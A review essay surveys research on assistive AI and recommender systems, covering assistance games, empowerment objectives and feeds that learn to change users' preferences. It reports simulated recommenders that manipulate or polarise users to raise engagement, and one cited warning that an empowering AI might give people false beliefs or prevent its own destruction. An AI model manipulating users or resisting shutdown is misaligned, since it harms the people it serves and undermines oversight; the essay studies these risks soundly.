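The paper's method, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The helper then searches through possible sequences of moves, using those predictions to estimate the reward. The table compares AssistanceZero with two imitation methods in tests with a simulated builder.

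| Helper | Share of the house built by the helper | Blocks the builder placed or removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 245 |
| Predicts the builder's next action, like code autocomplete | 2.3% | 240 |
| The same, then trained to imitate an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

Sixteen people then built a house four times, in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained helper, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitation-trained helper and 4.0 for the human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants liked how it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the other misplaced blocks itself.

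The imitator was a weak baseline because its examples of expert help came from about nine building sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test full training from human feedback, which they considered hard to apply to the game.

### A wrong model of the person

The main objection to assistance games is that the helper depends on a model of how people act on what they want, and a wrong model can make it confident in the wrong goal. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the usual models can be far off. A simulated builder based roughly on the noisily rational model finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Helpers trained with such near-rational builders did worst when paired with other kinds of builders.

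They responded by learning the model from people. They recorded five people building houses, trained a network to imitate them, and combined it with planning to keep small errors from accumulating. The resulting builder finished 26% of a house in three minutes and 75% in ten minutes, compared with 80% in ten minutes for real people. The helper trained with this builder then worked with 16 new people, which is good evidence that the method can succeed for one task.

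It succeeded there because the researchers had assigned the blueprints and so knew what everyone wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that behaviour alone could not have shown which of the builders' actions were mistakes and which reflected their wishes. There is no such blueprint for what a person wants from an evening or a career. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, add that assistance games assume a true reward function exists and can be identified, although people's goals change and may not be identifiable.

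### Helping without guessing the goal

A helper could instead try to widen what the person can achieve, whatever she wants. Empowerment measures how many different outcomes someone can bring about by her own actions. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for "Assistance via Empowerment", use the standard definition:

Empowerment(s) = max over p(A) of [H(S) − H(S | A)]

Here s is the present state, A is a sequence of the person's actions over a fixed number of steps, and S is the state those actions lead to. H measures uncertainty in bits. The formula takes the uncertainty about which state she will reach and subtracts the uncertainty that remains once her actions are known. It uses the way of choosing actions, p(A), that makes this difference largest.

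If a woman can reliably reach any of eight rooms, her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Her empowerment is zero if she is locked in one room. It is also zero if a machine carries her to a random room whatever she does, because knowing her actions then removes none of the uncertainty about where she ends up.

Du and colleagues compared this objective with goal inference in a small grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The helper could move the blocks but couldn't see where she wanted to go. The table gives her success rate over 100 trials and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

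| Helper's method | Trapped in a corner | Trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.4) | 100% (2.6) |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.5) | 55% (3.3) |
| Treats every space as a candidate | 90% (4.4) | 50% (2.3) |
| Increases empowerment | 100% (5.2) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference was faster when the list of possible goals was short and correct. When goal inference failed, the helper had usually pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the helper no new evidence to correct its mistake. The empowering helper would have moved the block because it was in her way.

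In the test with real users, 20 people played the computer game Lunar Lander, steering a spacecraft to a marked site with help from a software copilot. The copilot couldn't see the site but could override the player. People landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that also received a bonus for empowerment. They agreed more strongly that the second copilot made parts of the task easier. They also reported more control with it, but that difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions.

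Both copilots earned rewards in training for landing at the site, so the experiment shows that empowerment can usefully supplement a task reward, but not that it can replace one. The bonus was a rough substitute for empowerment, based on how widely the lander's final positions varied across ten random continuations. When the researchers gave it too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Landing gives up the freedom to go elsewhere, so a system designed only to keep a person's options open can stop them from doing what they wanted those options for.

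### Empowerment in a code editor

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that suggests code. They reason that typing predictable code gives a programmer little influence over the finished program, so the assistant should write that part and stop where she has a real choice. To make training examples, they cut existing programs off at random points and kept the longest continuation to which a language model gave a total probability above a threshold.

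Eighteen programmers compared this assistant with the same underlying model, untrained and limited to short suggestions.

| Measure | Empowerment-trained assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred for actual use | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

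These results are better evidence for stopping early than for avoiding inference about the user's intentions. The method needs no list of goals, but it predicts what the programmer will type next, which amounts to guessing her immediate intention. Also, all the problems were competitive programming puzzles, and much everyday code is less predictable in style.

High empowerment is not always good for a person who makes mistakes. Heitzig and Potham point out that the standard measure favours as many options as possible, even if they overwhelm her, and gives a helper no reason to ask for confirmation. Their alternative gives each possible goal a number C, the discounted probability that she will attain it given how she actually behaves. Her power is log₂ of the sum of C² over all goals, where 2 is their suggested exponent. Two goals she is sure to attain give her 1 bit, while four goals with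 a 50% chance each give her 0 bits.

With this measure, the best menu for a noisily rational person has about e^β − 1 options, where β measures how reliably she chooses. That is about 19 options when β = 3 and about 2 when β = 1. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the helper should ask a person who gives the wrong order 10% of the time to confirm once. They also warn that such an AI might give people false beliefs about one another to help them coordinate, or prevent its own destruction because people would lose its help. They suggest a middle course in which the AI weights goals by how likely the person is to have them. They have not tested any of this in experiments.

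### Who loses when one person gains

Empowering a user can take options from somebody else. For example, if an assistant reserves every meeting room to keep a manager's calendar flexible, her colleagues have nowhere to meet. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured this effect in small grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that moved boxes. They counted the bystander as disempowered if she had less influence over her future position than she would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

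Assistants that maximized the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. Assistants that inferred the user's goal did so in 49% to 96%. The gap was widest when the assistant could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated her movements as interference and froze her to remove it. The empowering assistant already modeled her movements as random, so it had less reason to freeze her.

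In a further test, the researchers rewarded the assistant for empowering both the user and the bystander. Among 106 layouts where the bystander had lost influence, this raised her empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals. Designers would still have to decide how much weight to give each person's options.

### When serving an intention changes it

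Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an AI can reduce people's control over their lives even if it infers their intentions perfectly and never lies. They define agency as having worthwhile goals to choose from in the future and the ability to achieve them. They define an intent-aligned system as one that recommends the action it expects the person to approve, given what she now intends. But its recommendations also shape what she intends later. They argue that optimization will tend to make her wishes simpler and more predictable, because this is often easier than satisfying complicated ones. People may not notice, because the feeling of being in control is unreliable.

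Simulations illustrate the argument. In them, a person chooses among four actions 10,000 times, and all four give the same average reward in the long run. In the simplest version, one action always gives 1 point, while another gives 100 points 1% of the time. The person chooses at random, so an AI that only watches should not favour any action. But its estimates jump after each lucky win, and it ranked the four actions best 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, respectively.

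Next they removed the AI and let random outside influences change how much the person valued each action. She kept choosing all four actions at similar rates. Then they added an AI that recommended the action it estimated she valued most. Each recommendation slightly raised that action's value to her. Although this effect was only 1/200 the size of the random influences, she ended up choosing one action almost exclusively. An AI that knew only her original values also narrowed her choices, but less.

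Such a small nudge can matter because it always pushes in the same direction. Random pushes of size 1, up or down, mostly cancel out, so 10,000 of them typically leave a net change of about 100. In comparison, 10,000 nudges of 1/200 in one direction add up to 50. The simulation therefore shows that a weak but consistent influence can outlast strong random ones.

Mitelut and colleagues wrote the nudge into the model by hand, and their AI never chooses between satisfying the person and simplifying her wishes, so the simulation does not show that an AI serving people's intentions will learn to change them. The model also leaves out things that could counteract the nudge, such as getting bored, hearing from friends and sometimes resenting being told what to do. With a nudge of zero, the AI's recommendations would have no effect, and if repetition made an action less appealing, her choices might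 stay varied. Whether options disappear in practice depends on how recommendations affect people's values, which the simulation assumes.

Evidence on that has to come from real use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations with AI assistants on a large scale, but it covers a different kind of disempowerment, which can occur even when a person has every option open. This includes cases where people's beliefs about reality become inaccurate.

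Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to evaluate their effects on a person's agency separately from how well they serve her intention, and to penalise a recommendation for every worthwhile goal it puts out of reach. In their simulation, a hard limit on how far the AI could shift values kept the person's choices more varied, though they call this result trivial. Outside the simulation, the AI would have to judge which of a person's possible goals are good for her, and her behaviour is weaker evidence of which goals are good for her than of what she is trying to do now.

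## A simulated feed that changes its users' tastes

Mitelut and colleagues' AI could not choose whether to change a person's wishes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) had already given a simulated recommender that choice in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They wanted a company to be able to predict, before launching a new feed, how it would change users' tastes. They used the term "induced preference shift" for a change in a person's preferences that results from what a system showed them.

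### Tastes on a dial

The simulation represented each feed item and each user's taste as a direction on a circle. An item's value to a user was the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Carroll and colleagues treated this value as engagement.

At each step the recommender chose a mix of items, and the user picked one by the noisily rational rule from the first section. Users expected future feeds to resemble the current one, so after each choice their tastes drifted towards ones that such feeds would satisfy. Someone whose feed is mostly cooking videos would grow keener on cooking, because liking cooking makes the feed more enjoyable. The idea comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

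Some tastes produced more engagement than others. The reliability number β in the choice rule peaked at 1 for tastes near 80° and at 4 for tastes near 270°. With an evenly mixed feed, the choice rule gives a user at 80° an average engagement of about 0.45 per pick, and a user at 270° about 0.86. All the users started near 130°, much closer to the lower peak, and with a random feed they drifted towards it. A recommender that moved them to near 270° instead would get more engagement from them.

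### Predicting a shift before launch

A real company has records of what it offered and what people picked, but it can't see its users' tastes or the rule by which those tastes change. Carroll and colleagues therefore generated 10,000 such records, each ten picks long, and trained a neural network on three-quarters of them.

The network estimated a user's current taste from past feeds and picks. The choice rule turned that estimate into a prediction of the next pick, and training adjusted the network until its predictions fit the log, without using any user's true taste. On records not used in training, the network estimated tastes almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rule for how tastes changed.

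To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it choose a feed for a simulated user, used the network to sample a likely pick, added the feed and the pick to the user's history, and repeated the process. They averaged many runs to forecast the effect on the whole population. For a recommender that showed items purely at random, which the log did not include, the forecast closely resembled what happened to 1,000 simulated users.

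All this depends on knowing the choice rule. Carroll and colleagues gave the network the correct rule. The network still did well when they made the rule somewhat wrong, but larger errors made its estimates worse. They acknowledge that even with the right rule, the log may not be enough to identify users' tastes, because different tastes can produce the same picks.

### Penalising departures from "safe" shifts

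Predicting a shift doesn't show whether it is bad. Carroll and colleagues listed shifts they considered fairly safe and penalised departures from them, which avoided having to define a bad shift. One safe shift was no change at all, and the other was the change that would occur with a random feed, which they called the natural shift.

The penalty compares how much a person likes an item now with how much they would have liked it with a safe taste. Suppose a viewer who used to like documentaries now picks wrestling. If the wrestling is worth 0.9 by her present taste and −0.2 by her original one, the gap is 1.1, and the penalty grows with it. With the weights the researchers chose, penalised training amounts to maximising the sum of three engagement scores, judged by present, starting and natural tastes.

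They trained myopic recommenders, which counted only the next pick, and long-horizon ones, which used reinforcement learning. The table gives average totals per user.

| Recommender | Engagement by present tastes | Same picks judged by starting tastes | Same picks judged by natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
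| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the myopic one by pushing users into one region of the dial, far from where they started. The items they ended up choosing were worth nothing to them by their original tastes. The myopic system pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

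The penalty kept tastes much closer to both safe cases. It cut the long-horizon system's engagement by 30%, to below that of the unpenalised myopic system, though Carroll and colleagues describe engagement as slightly lower. The loss was 14% when they trained both versions on the network's simulated users, as a company would probably have to. The penalty raised the myopic system's engagement, apparently by luck, since that system doesn't plan and they call its behaviour "somewhat arbitrary".

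The penalised long-horizon system has the highest sum of the three scores, but it was trained to maximise that sum. The result therefore shows that the training worked, but doesn't show that users were better off. If someone discovered opera through a feed and was glad of it, that change in taste would count as a departure from both safe cases.

The forecasts were also least accurate for the most manipulative system. For a long-horizon recommender trained on the network's simulated users without a penalty, the network's estimate of the combined score was 7.17, and the true score was 3.36. For the penalised version, the estimate was 15.15 and the true score 15.52. The network still ranked the systems correctly, so a company could use it to choose between two feeds, but it would be riskier to use it to decide whether one feed was safe enough.

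The simulated users had to pick something every time and could not close the app. Nothing outside the feed affected their tastes, and "preference" meant only what drove the next pick, not what a person wants over the long term. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting that rewarded manipulation, and that not every real feed necessarily does.

### Why a long horizon makes changing people pay

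A system that changes someone's taste usually loses clicks at first, because it has to show things the person doesn't yet want. Only a system that counts later rewards has a reason to accept that loss, as with the easy advice that raised a doctor's adherence. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) illustrates this trade-off with a small simulated feed of political news.

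The simulated feed recommends 30 posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user initially clicks left-wing posts 40% of the time and the others 10% of the time. Each right-wing post she sees makes her more likely to click left-wing ones, up to a limit of 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way. This rule greatly simplifies research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

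Suppose each right-wing post she sees multiplies her chance of clicking left-wing posts by 1.1. The table compares showing her only left-wing posts with the best plan that starts with some right-wing ones.

| Posts the system counts | Expected clicks, left-wing posts only | Expected clicks, right-wing posts first | Right-wing posts in that plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.20 | 3.18 | 1 |
| 15 | 6.00 | 6.98 | 6 |
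| 30 | 12.00 | 17.95 | 7 |

With a horizon of eight posts or fewer, polarising the user never increases total clicks. With a horizon of 30, showing seven right-wing posts first loses 2.1 clicks but gains 8.05 over the remaining 23 posts.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a standard reinforcement-learning method on five simulated users, and it found a plan of this kind. The system spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side a user was on, the second quarter mainly showing posts from the opposite side, and the second half showing what the user now clicked more often. It did the same with partisan users who were not in its training. For the centrist, whose tastes the posts could not change, it mostly recommended centrist posts. That contrast is good evidence that the system was exploiting its effect on users rather than exploring at random.

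A crude alternative that recommended at random for ten posts and then stuck with whichever source had done best earned a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced manipulation, although a safer policy would have earned about the same reward. But ten random posts include about three from the opposing side, so the alternative also polarised its users somewhat. It would be cleaner to compare against the same method trained on users whose tastes cannot change. The paper defines manipulation by this comparison but does not report it.

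A feed with a simpler strategy can also change opinions. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) presents a mathematical model of a news site that learns what one reader clicks. In the model, personalisation favoured more extreme opinions, and the strength of the effect depended on how effective the recommender was.

### Short-sighted systems that learn to invest

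If long horizons create the incentive, the obvious remedy is to make the system myopic. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether that works. A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by predicting better or by making its users more predictable, and the paper examines which training methods lead a system to do the second.

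One of the paper's tests is a game that a system plays against its own past. In each round it either cooperates or defects. Cooperating subtracts half a point from the current round and adds a full point to the next, so a system that counts only the present round should always defect. A system that cooperates gives up points now to get more later, much as the news feed does when it shows a left-wing user right-wing posts.

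A simple myopic learner passed the test and nearly always defected. Krueger and colleagues then trained many such learners side by side, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups the learners often came to cooperate, though each was still myopic. Those that had been cooperating tended to have higher scores when they were compared, so selection favoured them.

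A myopic version of Q-learning, the method Kasirzadeh and Evans used, also failed without any selection, cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last action, so cooperation mostly followed cooperation, which scores 0, and defection mostly followed defection, which scores −0.5. Like the uncorrected spreadsheet helper, it therefore misattributed an effect of its own earlier behaviour, crediting cooperation with a benefit that came from the round before.

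The researchers also built a toy news feed in which showing an article raised interest in its topic, and users came back more often the more they liked what they saw. Selecting among learners made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. The effect appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%. Among weaker learners, selection reduced the change.

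Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by repeatedly moving each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that another learner received the later rewards of its actions. This reduced cooperation to nearly normal levels in most versions of the game, but it did not work well in the news feed.

Companies select among feeds in a similar way when they test several versions and keep the one that brings people back. For example, YouTube's researchers compared settings of IS-Rec partly by their effect on daily users. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) argues that platforms care about engagement only as a means to an end, and would choose retention if the two conflicted. A company may therefore choose a ranking formula for its effects over months, even if the formula itself counts only the next click. It is unknown whether this selection is strong enough to favour feeds that change people.

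### Accurate recommendations that wear out a taste

In the simulations so far, a longer horizon makes things worse for users, but Samsun Knight, an economist at the University of Toronto, published a model in 2026 in which a short horizon harms them. Knight explains in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* that people enjoy a style more with exposure at first, as they learn to appreciate it, and less later, as they get sick of it.

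Suppose a listener rates her favourite style 6 out of 10 and an unfamiliar one 2. She would rate the unfamiliar style 8 after 30 plays, but the service judges it after 10, when she rates it 4, and drops it. She keeps hearing her favourite until her rating of it falls to 4. Throughout its trial, the service correctly predicted what she would enjoy. Knight's own example is hip-hop, which took two decades to become the best-selling genre in America and might have been dropped after an early test on listeners used to disco.

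Extending the trial would solve that problem, but Knight describes another that a longer trial may not fix. A service may treat engagement as a measure of a song's fixed quality, when it partly depends on how often the service has already played the song. It then plays a good song until the listener tires of it, and rates the song as mediocre. It never rests the song long enough to detect that a rest would restore her enjoyment. Its predictions can become extremely accurate as long as it keeps behaving the same way.

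*Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports that, in the model, such a service eventually stops trying unfamiliar things. Over 1,000 simulated trials, moderate errors in its predictions improved listeners' long-run enjoyment, because they gave listeners breaks from their favourites and exposed them to new styles. Large errors made listeners worse off.

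The simulation did not involve real listeners. Salvador (2026) points out in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that a service could also add variety on purpose instead of relying on mistakes. She cites Spotify's tests of a podcast recommender built for discovery, which increased listening outside people's habits by up to 5.4% and the number of new shows they discovered by up to 14.3%. The tests did not examine whether anyone had been getting bored.

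Knight recommends longer evaluation periods, which seems to contradict the other simulations. The disagreement is about how to judge a changed taste. Carroll and colleagues' penalty would discourage teaching a disco fan to love hip-hop, because that is an induced preference shift. Knight counts how much people enjoy what they get, given their tastes at the time. By that standard, the unpenalised long-horizon recommender was the best of the four in Carroll and colleagues' table, with 7.49 points. Neither standard distinguishes a taste a person is glad to have acquired from one that merely suits the service.

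### What happens when people switch feeds

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. Field experiments since then have mostly measured political opinions. Their evidence is strongest for effects on what people see, weaker for effects on what they do, and weakest for effects on what they want.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative study for this question. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed the newest posts from accounts they followed. Working without X's cooperation, the researchers paid active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

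Participants who installed a browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each feed, so the effect on what people saw is clear. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. A smaller share came from news organisations (11%, compared with 27%) and a larger share from political activists (27%, compared with 22%). The share of conservative posts was also higher (17%, compared with 15%), while the share of liberal posts was only one percentage point higher.

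The effects on behaviour and opinion depended on which feed people had used before. The table gives changes in percentage points compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (1,206 people in the comparison) | Algorithm switched off (3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
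| Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were. Switching on moved people slightly in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index of political attitudes. Republicans and independents seem to account for this shift, since Democrats' views hardly changed. Neither switch affected which party people identified with, how they felt about the other side, or how satisfied they were with life. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that political identities may take much longer to change than the several weeks of the experiment.

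Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the two switches to the accounts people followed. The algorithm introduced some users to conservative activists, whom they then followed. Users who later return to a chronological feed still see those activists' posts. Among people who had switched the algorithm on, the chronological feed would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than it did for those who had never switched. The explanation fits the data, but people who had originally chosen the chronological feed may also differ in ways the researchers could not measure.

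This changes how to read a large study that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 American election, in which Guess and colleagues replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary, the switch substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes or polarisation. The study is good evidence that switching the algorithm off does little to change attitudes or polarisation within its time frame, but it can't show that years of using the algorithm had little effect on them, because everyone in the study had already been exposed to it.

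A user's log starts after earlier recommenders have already influenced the user, so Carroll and colleagues trained another network to estimate a person's original tastes from later picks and then simulate what a different feed would have done from the start. This method worked somewhat less well than ordinary forecasting, even in their simple simulation.

Other studies have had mixed results. Gauthier and colleagues cite studies of Google's search engine and YouTube that found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which a system shows people ever more of what they already agree with. They also cite an experiment that used a browser extension to reorder posts within X's algorithmic feed. Moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down changed how people felt about the other party, whereas switching the whole algorithm on or off had not. In a 2018 experiment,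 staying off Facebook reduced political polarisation.

The X experiment did find that what a system showed people changed their policy priorities, which are a kind of preference. But it offers little support for the mechanism in the political simulation, where users moved away from the views they were shown. On X, opinions moved towards the extra conservative posts. The experiment also doesn't show whether changing opinions helped X's algorithm meet its objective. A feed that promotes whatever gets the most likes could have the same effect even if its training never rewarded it for changing people. To find out, researchers would need to know what the algorithm was optimising and over what time horizon, and to compare it with a version that could not meet its objective better by changing opinions.

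People's tastes in a feed are harder to detect than their opinions about Ukraine. Someone who keeps following an activist may have a lasting taste for the posts, or may just not have bothered to unfollow. Researchers could test for a change in taste by giving both groups the same unpersonalised page at the end of an experiment and comparing what they choose. If tastes take years to develop and wear out, as Knight assumes, seven weeks would also be too short to detect a change.

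## Eight objectives tested on a man shown conspiracy videos

Even if researchers could measure exactly how a feed changes people's tastes, its designers would still have to decide whether to serve the tastes people had before the change or the ones they have after it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight objectives for a system that can change its user's preferences and finds a flaw in each.

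The main example is a man called Bob, who does not want a video service to show him conspiracy theories. If the service shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more.

### A person whose scores can change

Carroll and colleagues define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which adds the person's "cognitive state", θ, to an ordinary Markov decision process. θ covers anything that affects the person's judgement, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The reward function, R_θ, varies with θ and scores any action as the person would in that cognitive state. Each action by the system affects the probabilities of both the person's next cognitive state and the world's next state.

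The model can also represent people's current views about a future in which their views have changed. For example, Bob can object today to what the service might show him next year, after it has persuaded him.

The researchers assume that the system knows every reward function and exactly how its actions change the person, so none of the failures below comes from misreading what someone wants, which was the problem in most of the earlier cases.

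Bob has two cognitive states, natural and influenced. Showing him conspiracy videos, called "pushing" him, puts or keeps him in the influenced state. Doing nothing returns him to the natural state or keeps him there.

| | Score for a push | Score for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Influenced Bob | +100 | −100 |

Natural Bob wants the service never to push him, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob wants it always to push him, even if he has recovered. No policy is best under both reward functions. The researchers call this normative ambiguity.

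Most people would probably side with natural Bob, but the numbers alone don't justify that choice. Carroll and colleagues show this with a second story, in which an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling through bad news on the sofa. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100. Once energised, she scores it at +100 and wishes the trainer would nudge her even when she is tired. All her numbers are the same as Bob's, yet many people would side with the influenced Diana. If they are right about both cases, any rule that uses only the numbers must get one of them wrong.

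The argument works because the model leaves out facts such as whether the videos are false and whether Diana installed the trainer herself. A model that recorded these facts could treat the two cases differently. The researchers accept this, but doubt that designers could record everything relevant for a system as open-ended as a social feed, which may influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once.

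### When pushing Bob pays

One natural objective is real-time reward, which adds up the scores the person gives at each moment. A feed that uses reinforcement learning to maximise long-term clicks has roughly this objective, because each click reflects the user's taste at the time. *Static vs dynamic alignment* similarly argues that an AI should keep adjusting to what a person wants now instead of what they wanted when developers trained it.

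If Bob starts in his natural state, the first push scores −100 and each later one +100.

| Steps the system counts | Push every time | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

The first push loses 110 points compared with doing nothing, and each later push gains 90. Two later pushes gain more than the first loses, so pushing Bob is the best policy once the horizon exceeds two steps.

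A defender of real-time reward could argue that if influenced Bob really is that much happier, the service has improved his life. This assumes that the two Bobs score honestly and on the same scale. Natural Bob could protect himself by multiplying his objection by the number of steps, but influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop exaggerating.

Another example in the paper makes the reply harder to accept. A person scores the system doing nothing at 5 and a push from it at 0. After a push, they score doing nothing at 25 and a push at 20. Both versions of the person prefer no push by 5 points. But over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50 points, while pushing nine times and then stopping earns 185, because the pushed person gives everything a higher score. Someone who cares only about how good people feel might accept that result, but Carroll and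 colleagues think the system should respect what both versions want.

### Theorem 1

Bob's arithmetic follows a general pattern, which the researchers prove as their Theorem 1. It covers people with two possible reward functions, where a particular action by the system reliably causes the change and nothing can reverse it. (Bob falls just outside it, because he recovers when the pushes stop.)

The theorem states that if the system can get a higher average score per step after changing the person than it ever could without doing so, then with a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward will change the person. The paper calls this an influence incentive, meaning that every best policy for an objective changes the person compared with the system doing nothing.

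The proof relies on the system losing points only once, when it changes the person, and gaining points at every later step, so even a tiny gain is enough. If the change loses 110 points and then gains only 0.1 per step, the system recovers the loss after 1,100 steps. A feed that shows 100 videos a day would reach that point in 11 days.

The theorem describes the best policies, and a real system might not find one in training. It also assumes that late rewards are worth as much as early ones. If each step of delay multiplied a reward by 0.99, the later gains in this example would never add up to more than 9.9 points, and the change would never be worthwhile.

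### What a short horizon hides

Shortening the horizon removes influence that takes many steps to carry out and gives other influence less time to increase the system's reward. It can also leave later losses caused by influence out of the system's calculation, as the researchers show with clickbait. As an illustration, suppose a reader who trusts a news site scores an honest story at 5 and clickbait at 8, but loses trust after seeing clickbait and scores every later story at 1. A system that considers only the next story shows clickbait. A system that looks two stories ahead starts with honest news, because that can earn 13 points in total, while starting with clickbait can earn at most 9. If it recalculates this way before each story, it never shows clickbait.

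According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon could also let a system learn how to make people addicted, which may take too many steps for a system with a short horizon to discover. In another example, influencing the person loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influence scores higher only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a designer who checked horizons of 5 and 16 steps would find no incentive for it.

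Some systems also have a longer horizon than they appear to. In 2016 YouTube chose videos by predicting how long the whole viewing session would last. Such a system simply picks the video with the highest predicted value, but each time it retrains on the sessions it produced, it gets better at choosing sequences of videos that keep people watching. The paper argues that with accurate predictions and stable conditions, it would end up with the same policy as a system that planned the whole session, so its true horizon is the period its prediction target covers. It adds that real services may not meet those conditions.

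### The eight objectives

The last two examples are Derek and Taylor. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though he would hate being one and would score each further step at −10. He is not pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. This case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI could talk them into either. Every possible version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome.

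| Objective | What the system maximises | Appeal | Case against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The total score, with each step scored by the person as they are at that step | Each moment matters to the person living it | Bob: pushing him pays from three steps onwards |
| Final reward | The total score, with every step scored by the person as they are at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Bob: pushing him pays even with one step, because influenced Bob does the scoring |
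| Initial reward | The total score, with every step scored by the person as they were at the start | The system gains nothing by making the person easier to please | Derek: the system makes him a poet and keeps him one |
| Natural-shift reward | The total score, with each step scored by the person they would probably have been by then without the system | It allows for people's natural development | The clickbait reader: the system keeps misleading someone who, without it, would still be trusting |
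| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies under which the person changes exactly as they would have without the system | It rules out influence completely | Taylor: the system can't help them get unstuck |
| Myopic reward | The score of the next step only, given by the person as they are now | The system has no future to invest in | The clickbait reader: the system misleads them at once |
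| Privileged reward | The total score, given by whichever version of the person the designers choose | If one version is right, the system should serve that one | Bob and Diana: the designers have to choose differently although the numbers are identical |
| ParetoUD | No single total: the system picks a policy that every version of the person scores at least as high as doing nothing, and that it cannot improve for one version without making it worse for another | No version would rather the system did nothing | Diana: only doing nothing qualifies |

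Initial reward judges outcomes only by the preferences a person starts with, but it still gives the system a reason to change him. Ambitious Derek wants to be a poet, and the system can make him one only by turning him into someone who hates being a poet. If Bob is already influenced when he starts using the service, initial reward also leads the system to keep him that way and to influence him again if he recovers. Asking Bob for his preferences again from time to time may not help, because he will ask for more conspiracy videos while he is influenced.

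The researchers think that training chatbots on human ratings, the usual method, is closest to the final reward objective, or to myopic reward if each reply counts as one step. These comparisons are loose because most training methods don't specify which version of a person the ratings represent.

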